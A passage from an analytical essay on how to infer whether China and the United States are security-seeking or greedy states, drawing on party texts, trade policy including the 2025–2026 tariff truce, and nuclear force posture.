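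The audience also matters, because a government has less reason to reassure a rival in a text meant for its own officials, although Chinese leaders know that foreigners read party documents. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) compares official and semi-official party texts and finds a struggle between left and right behind the public show of unity. Comparing two governments' accounts of the same conversation can also help. In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) describe a two-hour call between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that February. Trump listed Taiwan as one of several topics, while Chinese state media reported that Xi told him to handle arms sales to the island "with extreme caution".

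Comparing a state's statements over time shows whether it wants more as it grows stronger. A new claim made as its power grows is a warning sign of rising ambition, while a claim it has repeated for a century is only weak evidence of it.

The analyst should also look for statements that hurt the speaker. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a private threat can be informative, because it may damage the whole relationship, which a state that cares little about the issue will not want to risk. Such a threat is evidence of resolve, but frightened states make threats too, so reassurances that hurt the speaker are better evidence of motive. In 2003 President George W. Bush, standing beside the Chinese premier, publicly rebuked Taiwan's president for trying to change the status quo on his own. The rebuke probably lost Bush some goodwill among Taiwan's American supporters,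 and he would have had less reason to deliver it if the United States had wanted to separate Taiwan from China permanently.

Finally, the analyst should write down beforehand what would count against each hypothesis. In *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations), international relations lecturer Minran Liu explains that people who already believe China is ambitious can take its arms buildup, its anger at American deployments and even its fear of containment as proof. Liu asks what evidence would change their minds. The table gives some possible answers for both countries.

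| Hypothesis | Chinese statements that would count against it | American statements that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The state is security-seeking | Claims to territory it did not claim before; internal texts that call for dominating Asia even if the United States posed no threat | Internal texts that oppose unification even if Taiwan freely agreed to it; calls by serving leaders to end Communist Party rule even if China posed no threat |
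| The state is greedy | Public concessions on disputed territory that anger nationalists at home | Public limits on support for Taiwan that anger its supporters in Congress |

### China as a status quo power

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) applied much of this procedure to China in *What Does China Want?*, published in *International Security*. They challenged the view, common in both American parties, that China wants to expand its territory and dominate the world. They chose sources for their authority: the *People's Daily*, speeches by Xi and other senior officials, and *Qiushi*, a magazine that publicizes the party's latest policies. Their study draws on some 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, and uses computer-assisted text analysis to track China's stated goals over time.

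One of the three expressions the article examines is "struggle", which can sound like a call to fight foreigners. According to a review on the Sinica podcast's website, the authors found that the word overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty.

Another phrase is "the East is rising and the West is declining", which Xi has used since 2021 and which many in Washington take as a statement of intent. In a companion essay, *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), Kang and colleagues report that the phrase has appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. They think it describes a trend rather than a goal, since leaders mostly use it to argue for a stronger state at home. In a 2023 internal speech, Xi used it to praise China's development model but stressed that the model could not be exported.

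The last expression is a denial. Xi often follows the line about East and West by saying that China does not intend to change or replace the United States.

Researchers found that cooperation was the dominant theme of the 176 speeches mentioning the United States that Xi gave between 2012 and 2024. They also read, in Chinese and in English translation, 290 speeches that Xi and two of his foreign ministers gave between 2012 and 2025, and found no mention of wanting to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

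Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with keeping its regime stable than with expanding abroad. They describe its aims as unambiguous, enduring and limited. They call the aims unambiguous because Beijing says plainly that it cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign economic relations. They call them enduring because almost every major issue dates back at least to the nineteenth-century Qing dynasty. In 1895, for example, a Qing negotiator told Japan that Taiwan was a province and could not be ceded. They call them limited because China's claims have stayed the same or shrunk while its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

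Some of the evidence that China's aims are limited comes from its actions. China gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. In 1957 it removed two dashes from the line that marks its South China Sea claims on its maps, which many took as a gesture to North Vietnam. These concessions are harder to fake than speeches, but China made all of them when it was much weaker, and a greedy state that expected to grow might have done the same. China has not tried to reopen the Vietnamese treaties now that its economy is 14 times larger, which may be stronger evidence.

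### The same party as a challenger

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also reads party texts closely and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) argues that China has pursued three successive strategies to displace the United States from regional and then global order. As Mastro (2022) summarizes the argument in a review, China began by *blunting* American influence while hiding its own ambitions, because the Tiananmen protests, the Soviet collapse and the American victory in the Gulf War had made the United States look more threatening. After the 2008 financial crisis made the United States look weak, China moved to *building* its own order and institutions. It is now turning to *expansion* around the world.

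Doshi collected party texts in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' review of his book, these texts show that Beijing has considered the United States a declining power since 2016. Doshi also cites as evidence Chinese behaviour that is puzzling without such a strategy.

The two readings differ partly in how they treat rare statements. Kang and colleagues consider a phrase that appears in 32 articles marginal. But to someone looking for a strategy, one passage in the right speech may matter more than thousands of routine articles, because the leadership needs to tell its officials about a change of direction only once. Counting works best for finding what a government talks about most, which may not include a secret or long-term aim.

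A single passage can also support either view. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* quotes Xi's report to the 2017 party congress, which credits the party with propelling China into "a leading position" in economic, technological and defence strength. The essay treats this as a sign of growing ambition. Kang and colleagues could reply that a country can want to be strong without wanting to rule others.

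The two sides are testing different hypotheses. Kang and colleagues mostly ask whether China wants to conquer its neighbours or run the world, while Doshi asks whether it wants to end American leadership. China could want no territory beyond its existing claims and still want American forces out of Asia, in which case both would be largely right.

Even if Doshi is right about the strategy, that would not show that China is greedy. The events that he says set off the blunting strategy made the United States look more dangerous to the party, and a frightened government might want to push a stronger rival away from its coast. He describes an intention more than a motive. To show greed, he would need evidence that China would want to displace the United States even if it felt safe. His account of the period after 2008 comes closer, because China became more ambitious as its rival seemed to weaken,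 but a frightened state might also wait for a safer moment to act.

Scobell and He doubt that China's grand strategy can be found in texts. They note that neither Xi nor the government has published one, that scholars who look for it disagree, and that the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi argued a decade ago that China had none. They think official documents are a much better guide to Beijing's short- and medium-term plans than to its grand strategy.

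### The 2026 letters

*International Security* published four letters about the article in its summer 2026 issue, under the title *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, with a reply by Kang, Wong and Chan.

Doshi wrote the first and questioned the article's method. According to Pearls and Irritations, the criticism is that the article's selection of evidence makes it easy to treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Suppose there is a 40% chance that China is greedy, and that a greedy China would have a 1% chance of revealing its ambition in any one speech. If the speeches were independent, finding nothing in 290 of them would lower the estimate to 3.5%. But the speakers were Xi and two ministers who answered to him, so they were probably all following one line. If a greedy leadership had a 95% chance of keeping its ambition out of all 290 speeches, the estimate would fall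 only to 38.8%, so the silence is probably only weak evidence that China isn't greedy.

In the second letter, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting words can miss crucial evidence. According to ChinaMed's summary of the letters, their main example is the term "the United States", because Beijing usually attacks the country through euphemisms. In its May 2025 national security white paper, for example, China complains that "some countries" have launched tariff, trade, technology and public opinion wars against it. This clearly refers mainly to the United States, but a search for the name would miss the sentence. A sample of speeches that name the United States is therefore likely to look friendlier than Chinese rhetoric as a whole. Adding the euphemisms would reveal more hostility, but not necessarily more greed, since a frightened government would also complain of being under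 attack.

In the third letter, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones welcomes the challenge to the consensus but says the data show "what China says it wants", not what it actually wants. The article concedes that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but says they are at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government may not itself believe what it wants its people to believe.

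The fourth letter is by Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University.

One passage in the correspondence disputes the argument from continuity. It argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, China now acts more often and takes more risks because its capabilities have grown, as its clashes with neighbours show. It adds that a war over Taiwan would destroy the regional status quo, however old China's claim is. This seems right, since a government can want the same thing for a century and start planning to take it only when it has the means.

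Kang and colleagues base much of their defence of the method on the claim that China tells its own people the same things it tells foreigners. Gruffydd-Jones is right that this consistency does not reveal what leaders believe, but it could still matter if it limits what they can do.

### Do messages taught at home bind a government?

*What Does China Want?*, a post in the newsletter Pekingnology, argues that Beijing's peaceful claims should be taken seriously. Beijing repeats them in schools, on the evening news and in party training. The post argues that teaching 1.4 billion people that China does not seek hegemony makes it politically harder for the government to visibly contradict itself later. It also objects to analysts who accept China's threats as sincere but dismiss its reassurances as lies.

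If this is right, the promise constrains the government whatever its motive. But the public would have to notice a broken promise and punish it severely.

The Chinese Communist Party controls the media and can call whatever it does defensive. Kim points out in *Assessing China's Intentions* (2020) that Chinese leaders tend to describe even military pre-emption as strategically defensive. The evidence that publics punish leaders for breaking their word is unsettled. Fearon proposed that these "audience costs" make democratic leaders' threats credible, but 18 years later, Gartzke and Lupu's *Still Looking for Audience Costs* found no compelling empirical case for or against such punishment.

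Scobell and He think Beijing fears its own public more than anything else, but their examples are of leaders who cannot risk looking weak. Chinese citizens also learn that Taiwan belongs to China, which may make it harder for the government to drop its claim to the island than to break its promise never to seek hegemony.

A commenter on the Pekingnology post raised the more basic objection that very few states announce that they want hegemony before pursuing it. Imperial Japan spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western imperialism, and other aggressors spoke of protecting trade or, like Hitler, of reuniting their people. The commenter suspected that China's official statements would look very similar whether or not it had such ambitions. If so, the peaceful statements have a likelihood ratio close to one, even if they are repeated in every classroom.

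The reader's own examples suggest that aggressors may hide a wish for hegemony but often announce claims to "lost territory" beforehand, because they need to persuade their people that the land is theirs. The Qing empire at its height covered 13 million square kilometres, compared with about 9.4 million for China today. Beijing does not claim the difference, which lies in Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia, but it does claim Taiwan, most of the South China Sea and land along the Indian border. China's silence about Mongolia is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its silence about hegemony, and it would be a serious warning if Chinese schools began teaching that Mongolia must be recovered.

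### Public words, private words and actions

So far the evidence has been public. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied how much public statements influence a rival government compared with private ones and with actions. Their case was the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev twice threatened to end Western access to West Berlin. They photographed declassified documents in American archives and combined them with transcripts of Soviet broadcasts, for a total of more than 18,000 documents:

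- 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables, reporting what Soviet officials said in private
- 10,715 public Soviet statements that an American monitoring service had translated
- 3,726 White House documents showing what American leaders thought

To measure hostile actions, they searched *New York Times* coverage and found 91, mostly Soviet or East German forces stopping military convoys. They coded about 1,900 passages by hand for signs that the Soviets were willing to use force over Berlin, and trained a statistical model to code the rest. They then tested whether the White House recorded more concern in weeks when the Soviets said or did more threatening things.

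Actions had the largest effect. The White House produced about 2.5 documents a week expressing concern about Soviet resolve. In their main models, Katagiri and Min estimate that one more hostile action raised that number by 12 to 16% over the long run, and one more private threat from a high-ranking Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8%. The effect of a public threat was too small to distinguish from zero.

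This reverses the usual expectation that public words are more credible because they are harder to take back. Katagiri and Min attribute it to leaders making too many public statements to too many audiences. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev publicly threatened to impose a ceasefire alone. He did not intend to join the fighting and assumed that the Americans would see through his rhetoric. But the Nixon administration put American forces on worldwide alert to show resolve. The Soviet leaders were baffled, and many decided that the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

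The Berlin study is about resolve, so its ranking may not hold for evidence of motive. It also shows what the White House paid attention to, not whether it drew the right conclusions. Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about any reading of China that relies on published speeches. The private messages that most influenced the White House stayed secret for decades, and scholars cannot read the equivalent Chinese and American messages of today.

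### Joining stated aims to capabilities

Scobell and He think American analysts pay too little attention to what China's leaders say. These analysts count China's ships, missiles and factories, then assume China wants everything such power could get. Scobell and He propose reading capabilities together with stated aims by asking what Beijing's core interests are, what it thinks threatens them, and how it responds.

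The evidence here comes mainly from official texts. China's 2025 white paper places "political security", meaning the authority and rule of the Communist Party, at the core of national security. The other core interests are economic development, sovereignty and territorial integrity, including Taiwan. China's leaders believe that the United States wants to break up the country and end the party's rule. They see China as reacting to American moves, and under their military doctrine of "active defense" they promise not to attack first but to hit back hard if attacked.

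Scobell and He apply this to the 125% tariffs the Trump administration imposed in April 2025. Judged by its capabilities, China seemed likely to give in, because it depends on exports. Instead, its leaders retaliated with tariffs and limits on rare earth exports, and the two sides agreed to a truce in October. An analyst who had taken seriously how much the party fears looking weak at home would have been less surprised. But Scobell and He explained China's response after it happened, which is easier than predicting it.

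On Taiwan, they argue that China's buildup shows what it could do but not how it plans to use its forces. They believe Beijing when it says that it prefers "peaceful reunification", but Beijing sees war and peace as the ends of a continuum and counts harassment at sea, flights into Taiwan's airspace and economic pressure as peaceful methods. An analyst who took the phrase literally would be badly misled. They expect China to keep to this approach for as long as its leaders think it is working, and to become more likely to use force if those leaders decide it has failed. Because China's intention is conditional, Washington can influence it.

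This portrait of a fearful, inward-looking government fits a security-seeking state fairly well, but regime security can require more than protection from invasion. An ocean and a good deterrent can make a state feel safe from attack, but a party that also feels threatened by foreign news, foreign universities and the example of a democratic Taiwan may need to change a great deal beyond its borders before it feels safe. Scobell and He also accept that China's aims could grow. If it gained Taiwan, it might try harder to dominate the South and East China Seas, and perhaps later the western Pacific.

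### How China reads American intentions

Chinese leaders also infer intentions from capabilities. Scobell and He write that these leaders look at American military power, alliances and cultural influence and see a plan to contain China. Wang Jisi told American readers that Chinese elites see the United States as a "sinister challenge" to the Communist Party's authority and believe it has more tools for influencing China than it ever had against the Soviet Union.

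Ordinary Chinese people largely agree. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University, 87.5% of respondents thought the United States aimed to contain China's development, and almost half thought it was trying to subvert the political system. About 80% nevertheless viewed American citizens neutrally or positively. State media shape these opinions, so the survey partly measures the government's message. The results suggest that many Chinese people would not trust an American offer of restraint, but they are weak evidence of what the United States wants.

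Pelosi's visit shows how the two sides' suspicions interact. Freeman and Scobell told Kuo that Chinese officials saw it as part of an American strategy to promote Taiwan's independence. They said the officials underestimated how much domestic politics limited President Joe Biden's ability to stop it. The Americans noted that an earlier Speaker had visited 25 years before, and suspected China of using Pelosi's trip as a pretext to move its forces closer to Taiwan. Xi and Biden had spoken directly in July 2022. The Chinese side thought they had agreed that Pelosi would not go, but some American experts thought Biden had made clear that he would not prevent the visit.

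### American words under the same tests

A Chinese analyst applying the same procedure to the United States would begin with its strategy documents, which carry more authority than a senator's interview. Kim notes that the White House and Pentagon called China a revisionist power in documents from 2017 to 2019, a label that earlier administrations had avoided. The label shows what Washington thought China wanted, but it is only indirect evidence of Washington's own aims, since either a frightened or a greedy United States might describe its rival that way.

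American leaders are much more open than Chinese leaders about wanting their country to be the dominant power. Kang and colleagues cite leaders of both American parties who speak of global primacy and of the United States as the indispensable nation, and they find nothing equivalent from the Chinese Communist Party. Anyone who took these speeches as literally as Kang and colleagues take Xi's would conclude that the United States is determined to dominate. But the United States already leads, so it can describe its wish to stay there as defending the status quo, while China could not announce the same ambition without alarming other countries. This difference in openness may therefore come from the two countries' positions as much as from their motives.

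It is also harder to tell which American statements reflect policy. Beijing's messages are usually consistent, so a departure stands out. In Washington, officials and members of Congress speak for themselves, and a president's remark to reporters may be meant for voters. A single aggressive statement from an American politician is therefore weak evidence of policy. But an ambition shared by the whole American leadership would be hard to keep quiet, so silence about such an ambition is stronger evidence against it in the American case than in the Chinese one.

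In 2024 Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* called "No Substitute for Victory". *What Does America Want From China?* contains several replies by Doshi, Weiss and colleagues. Doshi, who had recently left the Biden White House, accused Pottinger and Gallagher of wanting unlimited confrontation until the Communist Party collapsed. The essay deserved about as much weight as Hu Xijin's tweet, because neither man was in government and a recent official had publicly rejected the idea, but a Chinese reader could easily have taken it as a sign of Washington's real aim. It would have deserved more weight if either man had returned to office and repeated the idea.

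American statements vary more over time than Chinese ones. Trump's first administration issued the 2017 strategy that called China revisionist, but by 2026 ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China* described his implicit message to Americans as one of coexistence. Trump himself may have changed less than this suggests. On ChinaTalk's *The Stalemate Summit*, Julian Gewirtz said that Trump had long seen the rivalry as mainly economic and was already attacking China's trade practices in 2000. Beijing can therefore read Trump's personal views fairly easily, but they are a poor guide to what the next president will want.

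## Reading trade and economic policy

Economic policy might seem better evidence of a state's intentions than speeches, because talking about peace costs nothing, while giving up trade with a rival loses money. Trade makes war more expensive, because a state that fights a trading partner loses a market and a supplier. A state's willingness to stay dependent on a rival may also show that it plans no war, since a government that expected to fight the United States in two years would be unwise to rely on American oil until then.

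Neither argument is conclusive. The British writer Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that modern economies were so intertwined that conquest was no longer profitable. He was probably right about the costs, but the European powers went to war four years later. Leaders may underestimate the costs of a war, or care more about territory or safety than about income. A state that depends on trade also has reason to fear losing it.

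Dependence on imports is weak evidence of peaceful plans, partly because companies often decide what a country imports and may be buying whatever is cheapest. A government that expects a short war may also see no need to replace its imports, and some governments attack the supplier itself. Germany hoped to seize the grain and oil it was buying from the Soviet Union. Hitler ordered preparations for an invasion in December 1940, and Germany signed a new trade agreement with Moscow the next month. Soviet trains kept delivering both goods until the night of the invasion in June 1941.

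### Copeland's trade expectations theory

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether trade accompanies peace or war depends on whether a dependent state expects the trade to continue. A state that does has a strong reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to be cut off may decide that its position will only get worse and attack while it still can.

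Let *B* be what a state gains from trade, *C* what it would lose if a rival cut off supplies it had come to rely on, and *q* the chance that trade continues. The expected value of staying at peace is then

*qB* − (1 − *q*)*C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 10 and *C* is 20. A state that is 90% sure trade will continue then values peace at 7, and one that is only 30% sure values it at −11. If both expect war to be worth −8, the first will keep the peace and the second will attack. The tipping point is a *q* of 40%. The volume of trade could be the same in both cases.

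To use the theory, an analyst therefore needs to know what the rival's leaders expect, which is almost as hard to observe as their motives. Threatening to cut off trade with a rival may restrain it, but the threat also lowers *q*. Under the theory, a state can attack without being greedy.

### Germany before 1914

Britain was Germany's largest export market before the First World War, buying about 14% of German exports in 1913. Russia supplied about 13% of Germany's imports. Germany also imported roughly a third of its iron ore and between a fifth and a third of its food, depending on how one counts.

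Copeland argues that German leaders expected this trade to become harder. France, Russia and the United States had raised tariffs in the late nineteenth century. From 1903 the British politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs favouring the British Empire, and Germany had few colonies to trade with instead. In Copeland's account, worry about markets and raw materials added to German fears of Russia's growing power. In September 1914, a month into the war, the German chancellor approved a list of war aims that included a customs union across central Europe under German economic leadership.

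But German trade was booming. Exports more than doubled between 1900 and 1913, British voters rejected Chamberlain's programme in 1906, and the United States cut its tariffs in 1913. Copeland can reply that his theory concerns expectations about future trade, but if leaders can be pessimistic during a boom, it is hard to say what trade record would count against the theory. The war aims may only show what Germany hoped to gain from a war it had entered for other reasons. War with Britain was also the surest way for Germany to lose its trade by sea, although some German leaders hoped Britain would stay out.

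In *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), Gartzke and Lupu argue that the First World War began among the less economically integrated states of eastern Europe, not among close trading partners, and that alliances then drew in the others. If they are right, the war is weaker evidence against the idea that trade promotes peace than people usually assume.

### Japan in 1940 and 1941

Japan fits the theory better. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, and its own wells met only about a tenth of its needs. In July 1939, the United States gave notice that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan. It restricted exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal a year later, and stopped all scrap iron exports in the autumn of 1940, after Japanese troops entered northern Indochina. When Japan occupied the south in July 1941, the United States froze the Japanese assets that paid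 for oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps, and by August oil shipments had stopped.

In December 1941 Japan had about 43 million barrels of oil in storage, enough for less than two years of war at about 25 million barrels a year. The Dutch East Indies produced more than 60 million barrels a year. Every month of waiting used up oil the navy would need to capture the oil fields there, so leaders who thought the embargo was permanent had a reason to attack soon.

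The 1941 US oil embargo on Japan may not have been intended as permanent. Some historians think President Franklin Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, and that officials turned a freeze on Japanese assets into a full embargo by refusing to release the money to pay for it. If so, Japan was reacting to a policy the US government had not fully decided on.

The main objection is that Japan's own expansion worsened its trade prospects. The United States tightened its restrictions as Japan expanded, and Japan could probably have kept its oil by giving up some of its conquests. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States to move south. Copeland traces Japanese fears to the tariffs of the Depression, but the Japanese army seized Manchuria in 1931, before Britain set up its imperial tariffs in 1932. The embargo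 explains the timing of the attack much better than the ambition behind it, and Japan looks most like a mixed state.

### Preparing to live without a rival's trade

Analysts looking for signs of a coming war watch for a state preparing to do without foreign supplies. But a state planning to attack expects an embargo in response, so it prepares in much the same way as a state that fears a blockade.

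| What the analyst sees | Why a state fearing blockade does it | Why a state planning war does it | What might tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles of food, fuel and metals | To feed people and run factories until trade resumes | To keep fighting after its suppliers cut it off | Stocks far beyond any plausible embargo, or weighted towards jet fuel and ingredients for explosives |
| Reserves moved home or into gold | A rival could freeze them | It expects a freeze once it attacks | A rush to move them when nobody has threatened a freeze |
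| Sanctions-proof payment systems | Its banks could lose access to dollars | To keep buying parts and selling exports during the war | Secret arrangements with a few wartime suppliers, rather than open use by ordinary companies |
| Import substitution, meaning home production of goods it used to import | A supplier could withhold them | To keep its arms factories running | Heavy losses accepted to meet a fixed date, with goods for munitions coming first |

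Stockpiling is common among states with no plan to attack anyone. Switzerland, for example, makes companies hold several months' supply of basic foods and fuel. A lack of preparations is also weak evidence that a state won't attack. German officials discussed a national grain reserve before 1914 but never built one. Russia moved much of its foreign reserves out of dollars after Western sanctions in 2014, but when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments could still freeze about $300 billion, roughly half the total.

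To judge whether a stockpile is larger than defense requires, an analyst has to estimate how long an embargo could last. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Outside estimates in 2025 put China's crude oil stocks above a billion barrels, or about three to four months of imports. A China that feared only for its security might want that much or more, since an American blockade in a war over Taiwan could last longer.

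China's grain stocks look more excessive. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and an even larger share of its maize stocks, with less than a fifth of the world's people. But China stored large amounts of grain long before the present rivalry, and the famine of 1959 to 1961 gave its leaders a reason unrelated to war. A sudden increase in the stocks would be more informative about China's intentions than their size.

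A jump in a rival's purchases can mislead an observer who helped to cause it. In the summer of 1940, Japan tried to buy far more American aviation fuel than usual. This alarmed officials in Washington and contributed to the American export restrictions that July, which gave Japan more reason to hoard.

A deadline for war preparations is probably better evidence of aggressive intent. In a 1936 memorandum, Hitler demanded that Germany's army and economy be ready for war within four years. A state that fears attack seldom knows when the attack will come, so it has less reason to make its fuel, food and financial preparations all peak at once. It might still work towards a date if it thought its rival was doing so. Outside observers may also be unable to see a deadline, since the most telling document in the German case was secret.

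### The tariff war of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to as much as 145%, including duties imposed earlier that year. Two days after he announced the first of that month's tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in products such as the magnets in electric motors and missiles, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

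The two governments cut their tariffs in May, but the dispute escalated again in late September, when Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China "dramatically" widened its rare earth controls (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The new rules covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material, and would generally have refused licences for foreign military use. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce.

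Each side could see the other as preparing for a wider conflict. The American tariff of 145% comes close to an embargo, and China's ban on rare earths for foreign armed forces would be useful to a country planning a war. The timing supports a more defensive reading of China, because both of its moves came within two weeks of American ones. But the timing is not strong evidence, since China had prepared the legal basis for such controls years earlier and a greedy state would also wait for a pretext.

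The tariffs are also weaker evidence of hostile American intent than their size suggests. Trump put tariffs on almost every country, including close allies, and the rate on Chinese goods rose so high largely because Beijing retaliated. Since the United States also taxes Japanese and European goods, it probably has economic reasons for taxing Chinese ones.

Whatever the motives, each government learned that the other could stop vital trade within weeks. In Copeland's terms, *q* fell on both sides.

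### What stood agreed by early December 2026

Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and in May the two countries established a Board of Trade to manage commerce between them. By early December these arrangements were in place:

- **The truce** runs until 10 January 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the two-month extension in September, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports.
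- **Chinese tariffs.** China is holding back an additional 24% tariff on American goods until the same date but is keeping another of 10%, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months*.
- **Chinese export controls.** China has suspended the controls it added in October 2025. They cover certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, as Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) lists them. The suspension does not extend to the licensing rules of April 2025.
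- **Blacklists and shipping.** China has also suspended special port fees and measures against a number of American companies. Washington has suspended measures against China's maritime industry and the extension of its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted firms. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, gives these terms in the state-run *Global Times*.
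- **Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods each way.** The two governments published their lists on 28 September. More than 90% of the products would return to the ordinary rates that each country charges most of its trading partners.

The tariff cuts were still only a plan. On 9 November, Yicai Global described the two countries as preparing to implement them. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting ten days later ended with no tariff changes.

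On 25 November the Trump administration proposed a new 20% tariff on China, on top of an existing 25%, and threatened to raise the new tariff to 40% if China broke the trade truce. ABC News' *Trump admin proposes new tariffs on China, EU* (2026) reports that the new tariff could take effect in January at the earliest. The proposal covers 14 trading partners and would replace tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down earlier in the year. The administration justifies the proposal by pointing to excess industrial capacity, which a Chinese spokesperson called a "false issue", according to Stevenson's *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs*. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Could potential US tariffs put the US-China trade truce at risk?* (2026) thought the truce would probably survive if the rate stayed at 20%.

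### What the truce shows about intentions

The $30 billion US and Chinese tariff-cut lists are weak evidence of either country's motives, because the two governments chose goods that neither would miss much in a war. ABC News' *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (2026) mentions fireworks, Christmas ornaments and soccer balls on the American list, and farm products, timber, coal and medical equipment on the Chinese one. Neither list includes chips, electric vehicles or batteries. A greedy state would be about as willing as one seeking security to cut tariffs on the listed goods, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

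The lists matter more to American exporters than to Chinese ones. At the pace of trade ABC News reports for the first seven or eight months of 2026, $30 billion is about a quarter of annual American exports to China but about 7% of annual Chinese exports to the United States.

Keeping the terms of the truce is slightly better evidence of China's intentions than signing it. Bessent said in September that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Figures from a Chinese industry body, quoted by Yicai Global, imply that Chinese imports of American farm produce fell by about 18% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, although the truce was in force throughout. The fall could reflect the remaining tariffs and cheaper Brazilian soybeans, or a decision to rely less on American food.

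The United States and China are both trying to reduce their dependence on each other. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a $12 billion reserve of critical minerals. China has cut its holdings of US government debt to little more than half of their 2013 peak while buying gold, and since 2015 it has built up its own system for cross-border payments in yuan.

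China and the United States also kept pursuing new restrictions. China Briefing reported in early November that Beijing had proposed export curbs on AI, biopharmaceutical and solar technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

A truce used in this way shows that both governments currently find a complete break too painful. It is much weaker evidence of what they will do when a break would hurt less. A frightened state and a state planning to attack later would both want time to remove their weak points. An arms cut by a state that expects to be stronger in a few years poses the same problem.

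A state that tries to keep its rival dependent on it is not necessarily aggressive, since a security-seeking state would also want leverage to deter others from cutting it off. In a 2020 speech, Xi called for making China less reliant on foreign supplies and international supply chains more reliant on China, to deter anyone from cutting China off. American power over dollar payments gives Washington similar leverage.

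Giving up economic leverage would be more convincing evidence of peaceful intent. China could license rare earth exports to American arms manufacturers for many years ahead, or the United States could accept legal limits on its power to freeze Chinese reserves. A state planning a war would be very reluctant to make such a concession, but a state that feared attack might be too. Montgomery identifies the same problem with arms cuts.

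Reducing dependence can also make a fearful state less dangerous. In the earlier example, suppose stockpiles and new suppliers halve the cost of a cut-off from 20 to 10 and leave the value of war unchanged. The state would then attack only if it thought the chance of continued trade was below 10%, rather than below 40%. For a greedy state, though, trade may have been one of the main reasons not to fight, and the same preparations weaken that reason.

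The most dangerous period is probably the middle of the process, when each side can see the other preparing for a break but has not yet replaced what it would lose. Two-month extensions do little to reduce this danger, because a refinery takes years to build and no government will cancel one in return for a two-month promise. A long agreement covering the goods each side most fears losing would do more to raise expectations of future trade, though a greedy state might also sign it to keep its supplies coming until it was ready.

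## Reading nuclear forces and doctrine

A government chooses its own nuclear weapons and pays for them over decades, so their design can reveal more about its motives than a tariff cut does. This is true only if a greedy government and a frightened one would build different forces, and often they would build much the same ones.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued in 1978 that how much a state's weapons reveal about its intentions depends on two conditions, which combine to give four possible worlds. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to take a rival's territory than to hold one's own. The second is whether observers can tell weapons for attacking from weapons for defending.

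| World | What weapons reveal about motives | Nuclear version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage, weapons look alike | Almost nothing, because both types of state buy the same weapons and have reason to strike first | Each side relies on vulnerable missiles aimed at the other's missiles |
| Defence has the advantage, weapons look alike | Little from the kind of weapon, but more from the amount, since a state can be safe with fewer arms than its rival | Each side relies on well-protected missiles with one warhead each |
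| Attack has the advantage, weapons differ | Attack weapons give a warning, but a frightened state may buy them too if defence costs too much | Submarines carry the missiles, but the rival can find and sink them |
| Defence has the advantage, weapons differ | The most, because a security-seeking state has little reason to buy attack weapons | Submarines carry the missiles, and the rival cannot find them |

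Europe before 1914 came close to the worst of these worlds. Leaders saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, and they armed and mobilised because they mistakenly believed that attack had the advantage. An observer therefore has to work out which of these worlds the rival's leaders believe they are in.

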